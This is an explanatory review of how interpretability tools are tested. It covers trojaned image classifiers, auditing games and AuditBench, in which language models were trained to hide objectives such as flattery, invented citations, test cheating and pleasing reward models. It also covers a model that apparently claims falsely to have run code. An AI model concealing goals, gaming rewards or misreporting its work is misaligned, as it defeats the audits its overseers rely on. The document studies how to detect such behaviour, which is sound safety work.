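Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew in advance that their model would overprice the apartment with three bathrooms, so they could measure how well people noticed the error. Interpretability researchers rarely know beforehand what a model gets wrong or how it works. If a saliency map suggests that a network recognises wolves by their ears, nobody has a known account of how the network does it to compare with the map. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately building a flaw into the model.

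Researchers train a flaw into a model, such as labeling any picture that contains a fork as a cicada, and confirm that the model has learned it. They then give the model to auditors, either people or an AI system, without revealing the flaw. The auditors search for it with the interpretability tool being tested, and the researchers score their answers against the planted flaw. The researchers also need auditors who search without the tool, to measure how much it helped. Including a model without a planted flaw is useful too, because it shows whether the tool leads auditors to reject every model.

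### Faulty classifiers and 54 testers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several flaws in image classifiers. They trained one network on pictures in which every bird was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. In other tests, they mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, replaced trained weights with random ones, and used kinds of pictures that the networks hadn't been trained on.

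The attribution methods highlighted the background in the first network. They were much less useful for finding wrong labels, because the map for a mislabelled dog looked much like the map from a network trained on the same picture with the correct label.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and attribution maps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives their median ratings for three of the models.

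| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, mostly because they could see that its answers were wrong. They rejected the model with random weights and the one shown unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. Maps matter more for the model that relies on the background, since it can give correct answers for a bad reason. Most testers said that its maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended selling it. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was no lower than the healthy model's. So a map can contain evidence of a flaw without leading people to act on it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that testers might rely more on maps in a field they know less about than dogs.

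The background test was also easier than a real search. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that the test assumed the false cue was already known, and that identifying an unknown one is harder. An explanation that highlights bamboo is much more informative to someone who already suspects the model is using the bamboo.

### Twelve trojans in one network

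Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A small patch, such as a smiley face, triggered four of them, a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, triggered another four, and an ordinary object in the photograph triggered the rest. The smiley face made the network label images "bullfrog" 96% of the time, while a fork made it label them "cicada" only 31% of the time. Some triggers worked on only one kind of picture. For example, a strawberry made the network label a red wolf as a goose.

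They first gave 16 attribution methods pictures that already contained a trigger patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector did. Success would have had limited value anyway, because an engineer with such a picture might notice the patch without an attribution map.

Feature synthesis can be used without a picture that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods, including two of their own. For each trojan, every method started from the wrong answer, such as "cicada", and produced ten images meant to show what caused it. A hundred people looked at the images from each method and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. The best method averaged 49%.

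The 49% includes some lucky guesses. If people recognise the trigger in a share *k* of cases and otherwise guess at random, then

0.49 = *k* + (1 − *k*)/8, which gives *k* ≈ 0.42

Even this test favors the methods, because an engineer would have no list of eight options and would often not know which wrong answer to investigate.

None of the methods worked for the style trojans. Another hundred people saw the images from all nine methods together and did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Images synthesised for inner neurons that promoted the wrong answer helped less than images synthesised for the wrong answer itself, which is evidence against inspecting neurons one at a time. Casper and colleagues suspect that several neurons recognise a trigger together, and that looking at many neurons also turns up distracting features.

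### Four secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that challenged other researchers to beat the 49%. One team did, by modifying one of the best earlier methods. Competitors could also use any method to look for four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon, for a total of 15 correct guesses out of 20. Researchers who could choose their own approach therefore did quite well, even without a list of options. Style trojans were still hard to find in the main challenge.

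Both entries that found everything compared the network with one that had no trojans. One of them tested the network's sensitivity to a long list of concepts and looked for those that affected the trojaned network but not the clean one. This is a sensible way to check whether someone has tampered with a network, if a clean one is available. It would be much less useful for a flaw that comes from ordinary training, because the comparison network would probably have it too.

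### Four teams and a hidden objective

The hidden flaw can also be a goal or a habit, rather than a simple trigger. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

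*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the teams used sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques. The teams found evidence of the objective by looking at which dictionary items were active. This is one of the better results for inner interpretability, because the teams had to discover something they didn't know, and somebody could check the answer.

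The game doesn't show how much the autoencoders added, because there were only four teams and a team that combines several techniques might have succeeded without one of them. The game also introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may reveal things the model avoids saying as an assistant. But Sheshadri and colleagues report that in another game that year, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

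A game with human auditors is also hard to repeat. Once the participants learn the answer, they can't play again with a different tool.

### AuditBench and its AI auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming problems that have no solution. They trained each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used one of two kinds of training to stop each model from confessing, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

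The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Share of searches that succeeded |
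|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages written in the user's place, from many automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Replies with the first words already chosen, from many automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, using only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped mainly on the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. There they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training against confessing. When that training was stronger, auditors with white-box tools did slightly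 worse than auditors who could only chat with the model.

One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. In the easiest version of this model, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 searches by chatting alone. It found the behaviour in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because dictionary items about AI governance prompted it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The autoencoder therefore improved on chatting, but less than the other three tools did.

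The comparison was somewhat unfair to the white-box tools that read activations. These tools ran only on 50 general prompts that the researchers had fixed in advance, so an auditor who began to suspect something about AI regulation couldn't use them to examine the model's activations as it discussed a particular law. The best black-box tools could take a hint from the auditor and generate up to 100 new prompts based on it. Part of their advantage may come from this flexibility, which white-box tools could also be given.

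The auditor also failed to act on useful evidence. On the model that cheated at programming, the autoencoder returned items about competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with black-box evidence and suggest that more capable agents may use their tools better.

Black-box tools had an advantage on models trained on documents. Raw-text continuation found the behaviour in 83–87% of searches on these models, probably because it led them to reproduce text like the documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chatting with the model by more than 2.1 percentage points.

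Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Suppose 5 in 100 models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor detects 58% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. It would flag about three models correctly and nine or ten wrongly. This is a practical concern, because the honesty vector often made models report faults they didn't have.

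### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, and the auditor knows a flaw exists. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can also leave obvious traces in its activations. For instance, when researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active just before the model replies but appears nowhere in the conversation.

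Other differences make planted flaws harder to find. Researchers often train the model to conceal them, and the flaws can be arbitrary. Someone might guess that a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow in the photographs, but would have no reason to suspect that it labels images containing forks as cicadas.

Szablewski and colleagues varied the training method used to plant a flaw and found a "vast degree of variance" in how well the same interpretability method worked. Few of the patterns they found held across different behaviours, methods and models. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which used models trained on medical questions, found that measures of a planted flaw's realism correlate with how well auditors do, though it doesn't establish that realism causes the difference. A tool that succeeds with one kind of planted flaw could therefore fail with another, or with a natural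 one.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for surprising replies. Google's Gemma model, for example, misdescribed a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. Researchers can make such an edit and count the mistakes to get a correct answer to check the tools against, without planting anything.

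They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked how likely a particular edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. All three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted flaws, but none improved the predictions for either model studied. The result was similar when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

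The tools' reports usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's reports explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The simple strategy that works on secret words also fails here, because the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt and finding it in the activations isn't suspicious.

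This is a serious negative result for these tools, but it isn't a clean comparison of natural and planted flaws. AuditBench's auditor had to discover an unknown behaviour, while Opus already knew the behaviour and had to predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and activation patching, because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment Opus was supposed to predict. To isolate the effect of planting, researchers would need to give auditors the same task and tools for both kinds of flaw.

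Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did use one procedure on both, though it doesn't involve explaining the model. They train a small fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how well the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it more easily than one that doesn't.

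The first tests used five planted behaviours and ten ways of prompting the models to reveal them. The prompts couldn't distinguish the flawed models from healthy ones, but the limited training could. The training also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, although Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

For a natural test, they used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Other researchers had discovered this through a large search for unusual prompts, which found no prompts that made the model lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. With only 5% of the adjustable parameters trained, the model's score for false claims about code was 64% of its score with all of them trained. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero.

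So the method worked on at least some flaws of both kinds. Its main limitation is that the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, so the method would be little help in finding behaviours that nobody has thought of. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

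## Comparisons with simpler methods

AuditBench's auditor found more hidden behaviours with automated prompting than with a sparse autoencoder. Researchers had already compared autoencoders with simpler methods on more routine tasks, such as making a model write about a chosen topic or detecting that topic in its activations. Autoencoders had taken up much of the field's effort since late 2023, so these comparisons also tested whether that effort was well spent.

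### What the training objective rewards

An autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations *x* from a few dictionary items, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the training objective for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active items)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each active item. Training minimizes the total, but a smaller total doesn't necessarily mean a more useful dictionary.

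Suppose a dictionary has room for one more item and λ is 0.05. An engineer would like an item for the model noticing that it is in a test. This happens on 1 token in 100,000, and leaving it out adds 10 to the squared error each time. A dull punctuation pattern occurs on 1 token in 100, and leaving it out adds only 0.1. The average improvement from adding each item is

noticing a test: (10 − 0.05)/100,000 ≈ 0.0001

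punctuation: (0.1 − 0.05)/100 = 0.0005

The punctuation item improves the loss five times as much, so training favours it. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that real autoencoders favour common topics for the same reason.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether progress on autoencoders had made them more useful. They built probes from eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when much of the work aimed at lower error for a given sparsity. Probes built on the newer designs were slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Probes also worked better with autoencoders that had more active items, which the second term of the loss discourages.

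### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with a range of other methods on two layers each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. It took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features. The methods that needed training examples got 144 per concept, half of which a language model had written to include the concept.

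In the steering test, each method tried to make Gemma work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This rule is sensible because a strong enough steering vector can make a model mention the bridge in every sentence and ignore the question.

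In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't, including some that used a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
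| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder item, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder item, chosen using the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

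Prompting was by far the best way to steer. The difference between averages, which takes almost no computation once the examples exist, beat the autoencoder on both tests. But most methods that work on activations steered badly. The linear probe steered even worse than the autoencoder, although it was among the best detectors.

Much of the autoencoder's poor detection score came from its labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is about as good as counting words, which suggests that the texts were easy to tell apart and that small differences near the top of the column mean little. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder did poorly partly because Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to miss abstract concepts.

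Better labels can't be the whole explanation for steering, however, because the items that were best at detecting a concept steered no better.

### Rematches in 2025 and 2026

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered an explanation. Some dictionary items respond to a pattern in the text the model reads, and others push the model to write particular words, but few do both. The first kind is more common in early layers and the second in late ones. For example, an item in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", but turning it up far enough to have any effect made the model write "school school school". Turning up an item in layer 22 that promoted the word "hair" led to a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

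Arad and colleagues therefore tested each item before using it. They amplified it while the model processed the neutral phrase "In my experience," and checked whether the words it should promote became more likely. They then dropped the items that had little effect and repeated AxBench's steering test on the larger Gemma model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as Wu and colleagues ran it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
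| Autoencoder, as Arad and colleagues ran it, all items | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, weak items removed | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. That is right compared with the original AxBench scores, but their own run scored higher than those even before they removed any items. Removing weak items multiplied their score by 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The new average also covers only the items that passed the test. An engineer could write a prompt for any concept, but she would need another method if no item for her concept passed.

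Jørgensen and Hansen tried better labels, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for dictionary items that were active in posts with a given tag, and chose a separate steering strength for each item. On several of the sites, these items steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

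This is a real improvement, but the score isn't directly comparable with LoRA's, which came from AxBench's original concepts. Topics like baseball are easier. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. The method also gives up one of the main attractions of autoencoders, that they need no labelled data. Someone with thousands of posts tagged "baseball" could train a direction for baseball directly.

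Later in 2026, researchers continued to look for ways to choose items. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the items most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer toward it. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the arrangement of directions in the dictionary partly predicts how strongly an item needs turning up. On one of their models, it predicted whether an item could steer at all, but not how strongly the items that could steer needed turning up.

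These results suggest that AxBench made autoencoders look worse than they are, but that its ranking of prompting above them still holds. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair competitor because developers train these models to follow instructions, but they agree that this doesn't matter to someone who just wants the model to write about baseball. They also call steering with dictionary items a kind of controlled damage to the model, which makes steering this way more suitable for experiments than for products.

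### Probes on 113 datasets

Comparing probes avoids the problem that chatbots are trained to obey prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball or whether a sentence was grammatical. They ran each text through a model, mainly the larger Gemma, and trained classifiers on the model's activations.

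Each autoencoder probe was a simple classifier trained on the 16 or 128 dictionary items whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. Using only a few meaningful items was meant to make the probe less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. It was compared with five standard classifiers that used the original activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding autoencoder probes to an engineer's options would improve her results. Their imagined engineer picked the method that did best on a separate validation set, because picking by test score would favour whichever method had the most versions. With plenty of balanced data, she picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average test score was slightly lower than when she had no autoencoder probes to choose from.

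They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have helped autoencoders:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They made one answer much rarer than the other.
- They gave up to half of the training examples random wrong labels.
- On eight tasks, they changed the test texts, for instance by translating them.

Autoencoder probes gave no average advantage in any of these conditions. In one task, a single dictionary item detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it responded mainly to the English words, which was not clear from its description, "mentions of living rooms".

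An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. It used one dataset and combined information from every token in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they let autoencoder probes use every token, the probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes were still limited to the last token. Once the competing probes could also use every token and learn which ones to weight most heavily, the autoencoders' share fell to 8.7%, because most of their advantage had come from reading more of the text.

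Kantamneni and colleagues don't think this result settles whether autoencoders are useful in general, because probing is only one use for them, and even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve a probe only slightly. Neel Nanda was the study's senior author, so it is not independent of Google DeepMind's later decision about autoencoders.

A Google DeepMind team expected a probe built from a few interpretable autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data. It tested this on detecting harmful intent and published the results in March 2025. That December, Google DeepMind wrote that the prediction "by and large seems to have been false". It mentioned one partial exception, a study in which autoencoders detected personal information better than simpler methods did, but did worse when all the data was in English.

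### Unlearning, circuits and causal variables

Unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a model while leaving the rest alone. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Farrell and others tried to remove knowledge about biological weapons by holding the activity of related dictionary items at fixed values. This method worked less well than existing ones. Google DeepMind also counts unlearning among its disappointments with autoencoders.

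Autoencoders have outperformed other methods in some comparisons. In another 2024 study, switching off dictionary items worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are compact codes for searching text. The researchers knew the concept in advance but had little labelled data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders had no general advantage when data was scarce, so this result may be a special case. They note that each positive study examined one example closely, and that the competing methods varied in quality.

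Researchers have also begun to compare methods for explaining how a model works, a task that prompting can't do. MIB, a benchmark from 2025, tests methods for finding circuits and methods for finding causal variables. A causal variable is an intermediate value that the model computes on the way to its answer, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers had studied both problems widely but had no common way to compare their methods. An early result on a related problem was discouraging for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues report that Chaudhary and Geiger found autoencoders' dictionary items worse than ordinary neurons at separating different facts about geography in GPT-2 small.

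### Where autoencoders do well

Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders are good at suggesting things researchers hadn't thought of. Someone who already knows what to look for will do better by building a dataset about it. This difference follows from how the two kinds of method find a direction.

A probe starts with examples of the concept and can choose any direction in the activations that separates them from other examples. A dictionary item is a direction that somebody else's training run found useful for reconstructing all kinds of text. It may only roughly match the concept. Suppose the ideal direction for a concept is *u*, and the closest dictionary item is

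*d* = 0.8*u* + 0.6*v*

where *v* is an unrelated direction at right angles to *u*. To add one unit of *u*, a researcher has to add 1.25 units of *d*, which also adds 0.75 units of *v*. That could change the model's behaviour in ways nobody wanted. AxBench found that stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions, so a poorly aimed direction is a serious disadvantage.

Researchers need examples of a concept to train a probe for it, so they can't train one for a concept nobody has thought of. An autoencoder doesn't need such examples, because training gives an item to any pattern that helps enough with reconstruction. Google DeepMind's best-known example is the finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Researchers didn't use refusals to search for the directions that represent this, but steering with those directions affected how readily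 the model said it didn't know.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI-written texts. One dictionary item separated the two quite well, with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones often with a space. A classifier could therefore do well without learning anything about writing style. They later reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most. The autoencoder wasn't necessary, but it gave them the idea. It is also more convenient, since Neuronpedia already describes its items, and it can separate patterns that a probe would combine into one direction.

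The evidence for this strength is weaker than the evidence against autoencoders as probes. It consists mostly of successful cases, and nobody has counted the suggestions that wasted a researcher's time. One successful case is the game in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Google DeepMind admires that study but points out that some of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so part of the teams' success amounted to a sophisticated text search. AuditBench compared how well tools help discover something unknown, and the autoencoder usually helped less than automatic prompting.

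### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. The team had hoped they would give a readable description of any activation, which would have made most other interpretability work easier. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up its goal of reverse-engineering networks almost completely, and would work on problems that seemed important for making advanced AI safe.

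The team said it had made "significant tactical errors" in using the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity to measure its progress. It had designed autoencoders with better scores and shown that the method worked on large models. But in the six months after Anthropic's first major paper on autoencoders in 2023, the team learned little about whether autoencoders could provide the description it wanted. It learned much more from tasks such as probing and unlearning, where autoencoders could perform worse than simpler methods.

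These defeats were only part of the reason for the change. The team was also disappointed with progress on reverse-engineering in general, both its own and other people's. It thought newer models offered better things to study, such as signs of scheming or of noticing a test, which earlier models had hardly shown. It also wanted research that would produce useful results within about ten years, preferably sooner, in case very capable AI arrived soon. A researcher who expects very capable AI to take many decades has less reason to follow the team.

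The DeepMind team claimed only that autoencoders hadn't justified the amount of work the field was putting into them, not that they were useless. It remained enthusiastic about using them to look for evidence that a model is scheming. It described reverse-engineering as one bet among several and couldn't rule it out. Its more controversial claim was that reverse-engineering should have to prove itself on tasks too. A complicated method that verifiably did so would be welcome.

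### Deep science or marginal gains

One commenter on the announcement objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. If they had considered only ideas likely to be useful within ten years, they might have worked on something else. The commenter also regarded mechanistic interpretability as one of very few kinds of safety research that were reliably good, because it aimed at principled understanding. Pragmatic work, the commenter argued, might drift toward producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

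Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that many of them together could greatly reduce the danger from AI. Attempting a scientific revolution might reduce it further or waste a lot of time. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but argues that a great idea and a hopeless one can look equally unproductive for months, so researchers need a way to tell when to stop.

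Like Bau's story about Galileo, these examples can't show how often undirected research succeeds, but they do support the claim that researchers shouldn't have to know a discovery's use in advance. They don't justify exempting research from testing, since astronomers could check Newton's theory against the planets' motions. Google DeepMind similarly says that a plan for making AI safe matters less when the goal is scientific understanding, but that objective tests matter just as much.

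The two sides could therefore agree about standards and still disagree about how many people should do each kind of work. The team's case on that question is weak, because the team admits it has trouble telling whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering.

### A scoreboard that prompting wins

AxBench illustrates the other major objection, that methods can score well on practical tests without explaining anything. Its best steering method was prompting, which didn't show how Gemma represents the Golden Gate Bridge. If researchers drop every method that loses to prompting, they may have no methods left when they face a model whose answers they can't trust.

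The team replies that researchers can design tasks to imitate a future in which people can't judge what an AI writes. For instance, they can forbid the investigator to read the model's outputs, or show the outputs only to a weaker model. The team also no longer believes that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than those that don't, because it has seen both kinds mislead people.

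Prompting does not always perform best either. In AxBench's detection test, two methods that use activations, difference-in-means and a linear probe, scored slightly higher than asking a language model whether the concept was present. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from noticing that it was being tested, a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as autoencoders. Complicated methods have done worst most consistently, which is a much bigger problem for autoencoders than for the study of activations.

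It is still hard to know how these rankings would change if a model actively deceived its investigators. On AuditBench's hardest models, which were more strongly trained not to confess, automatic prompting lost nearly all its advantage over simply chatting with the model.

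## How much of a network has been explained

Estimates since 2023 of how much of a network researchers can explain range from less than 0.01% to about 90%, mainly because they have counted different things. Researchers need to know this share if they want to reverse-engineer whole networks, the goal that Google DeepMind's team gave up in 2025, but an engineer can steer a chatbot without understanding most of what it computes.

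### GPT-4 describes 307,200 neurons

In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* describes how they automated the work. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, saw the activation on each token, and wrote a short description, which might be "words about cold weather". It then used only the description to guess the neuron's activations on other passages. The researchers compared the guesses with the real activations:

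score = correlation between guessed and real activations

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. The square of the score gives the share of the neuron's variation that the guesses account for, so the researchers' threshold of 0.7 corresponds to about half (0.7² = 0.49). Of the 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) scored above 0.7.

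Even that figure came from a mix of random passages and ones that strongly activated the neuron. When the researchers used only random passages, the number of neurons above the threshold fell to 732, or 0.2%. In his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata calls 1.7% the result of "our most generous measure".

A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no simple explanation. GPT-4 might have written a poor description, or made poor guesses from a good one. The 1.7% is therefore the success rate of one procedure with the tools of 2023. Even a high score shows only that the description can be used to predict when the neuron is active, not what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

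### What autoencoders and attribution graphs left out

Such results encouraged researchers to look for other units. Anthropic's first major paper on autoencoders, also from 2023, rated how interpretable the neurons in a small one-layer model were. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14. According to Cammarata, this score meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

Researchers could measure an autoencoder's coverage by how much of a model's activity its dictionary reproduced. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, fully trained autoencoders accounted for 85% of the variation in Gemma's activations. The missing 15% may affect the model more than its size suggests. In 2024 Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million items on GPT-4's activations and fed its reconstructions back into the model. GPT-4 then predicted text only about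 as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The share of a network that has been reconstructed is also an upper limit on the share that has been explained, since someone still has to work out what the items mean and how they affect each other. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes Chris Olah's worry that a large fraction of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

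In March 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs to try to explain how items like those in an autoencoder's dictionary work together. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, made of such items. For a single prompt, they traced which active items strengthened which others on the way to the answer. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed items for Texas contributing to the answer "Austin". The substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so the researchers made up the difference with error terms, whose contents nobody has explained.

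The Anthropic team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. This is a share of prompts, so it can't be compared with a share of neurons. The team also chose the prompts and judged for itself what counted as satisfying. Even a successful graph is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens. It could show that information about Texas reached the last token without showing why a head attended to the token that information came from.

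### Cammarata returns to the neuron

Cammarata argues, in an essay he calls an informal working hypothesis, that single neurons are readable. If he is right, researchers may not need a substitute for them. He began with InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, which he now considers a detector of V shapes.

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata came up with the V-shape idea in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. A quick idea can still be a good hypothesis if it makes testable predictions. This one predicts that the neuron will respond to other pointed things, and it does respond to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face, according to Hindustan Times, although a dobermann looks more like a cat than a pool table does. Head Topics also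 reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If cats without a visible V also activate the neuron, "V shape" is an incomplete description.

Cammarata's general explanation is what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one meaning, then adds meanings related to it, then meanings related to those. One language-model neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

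Under superposition, a network would pack unrelated concepts into one neuron because they rarely occur together, so a researcher who knew one of the neuron's meanings could infer almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, the meanings should be connected by steps that researchers can observe during training. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and has seen the pattern everywhere he looked.

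In an extract quoted by thezvi, he also describes a neuron in a frontier language model that seemed like a counterexample. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found words beginning with "pr".

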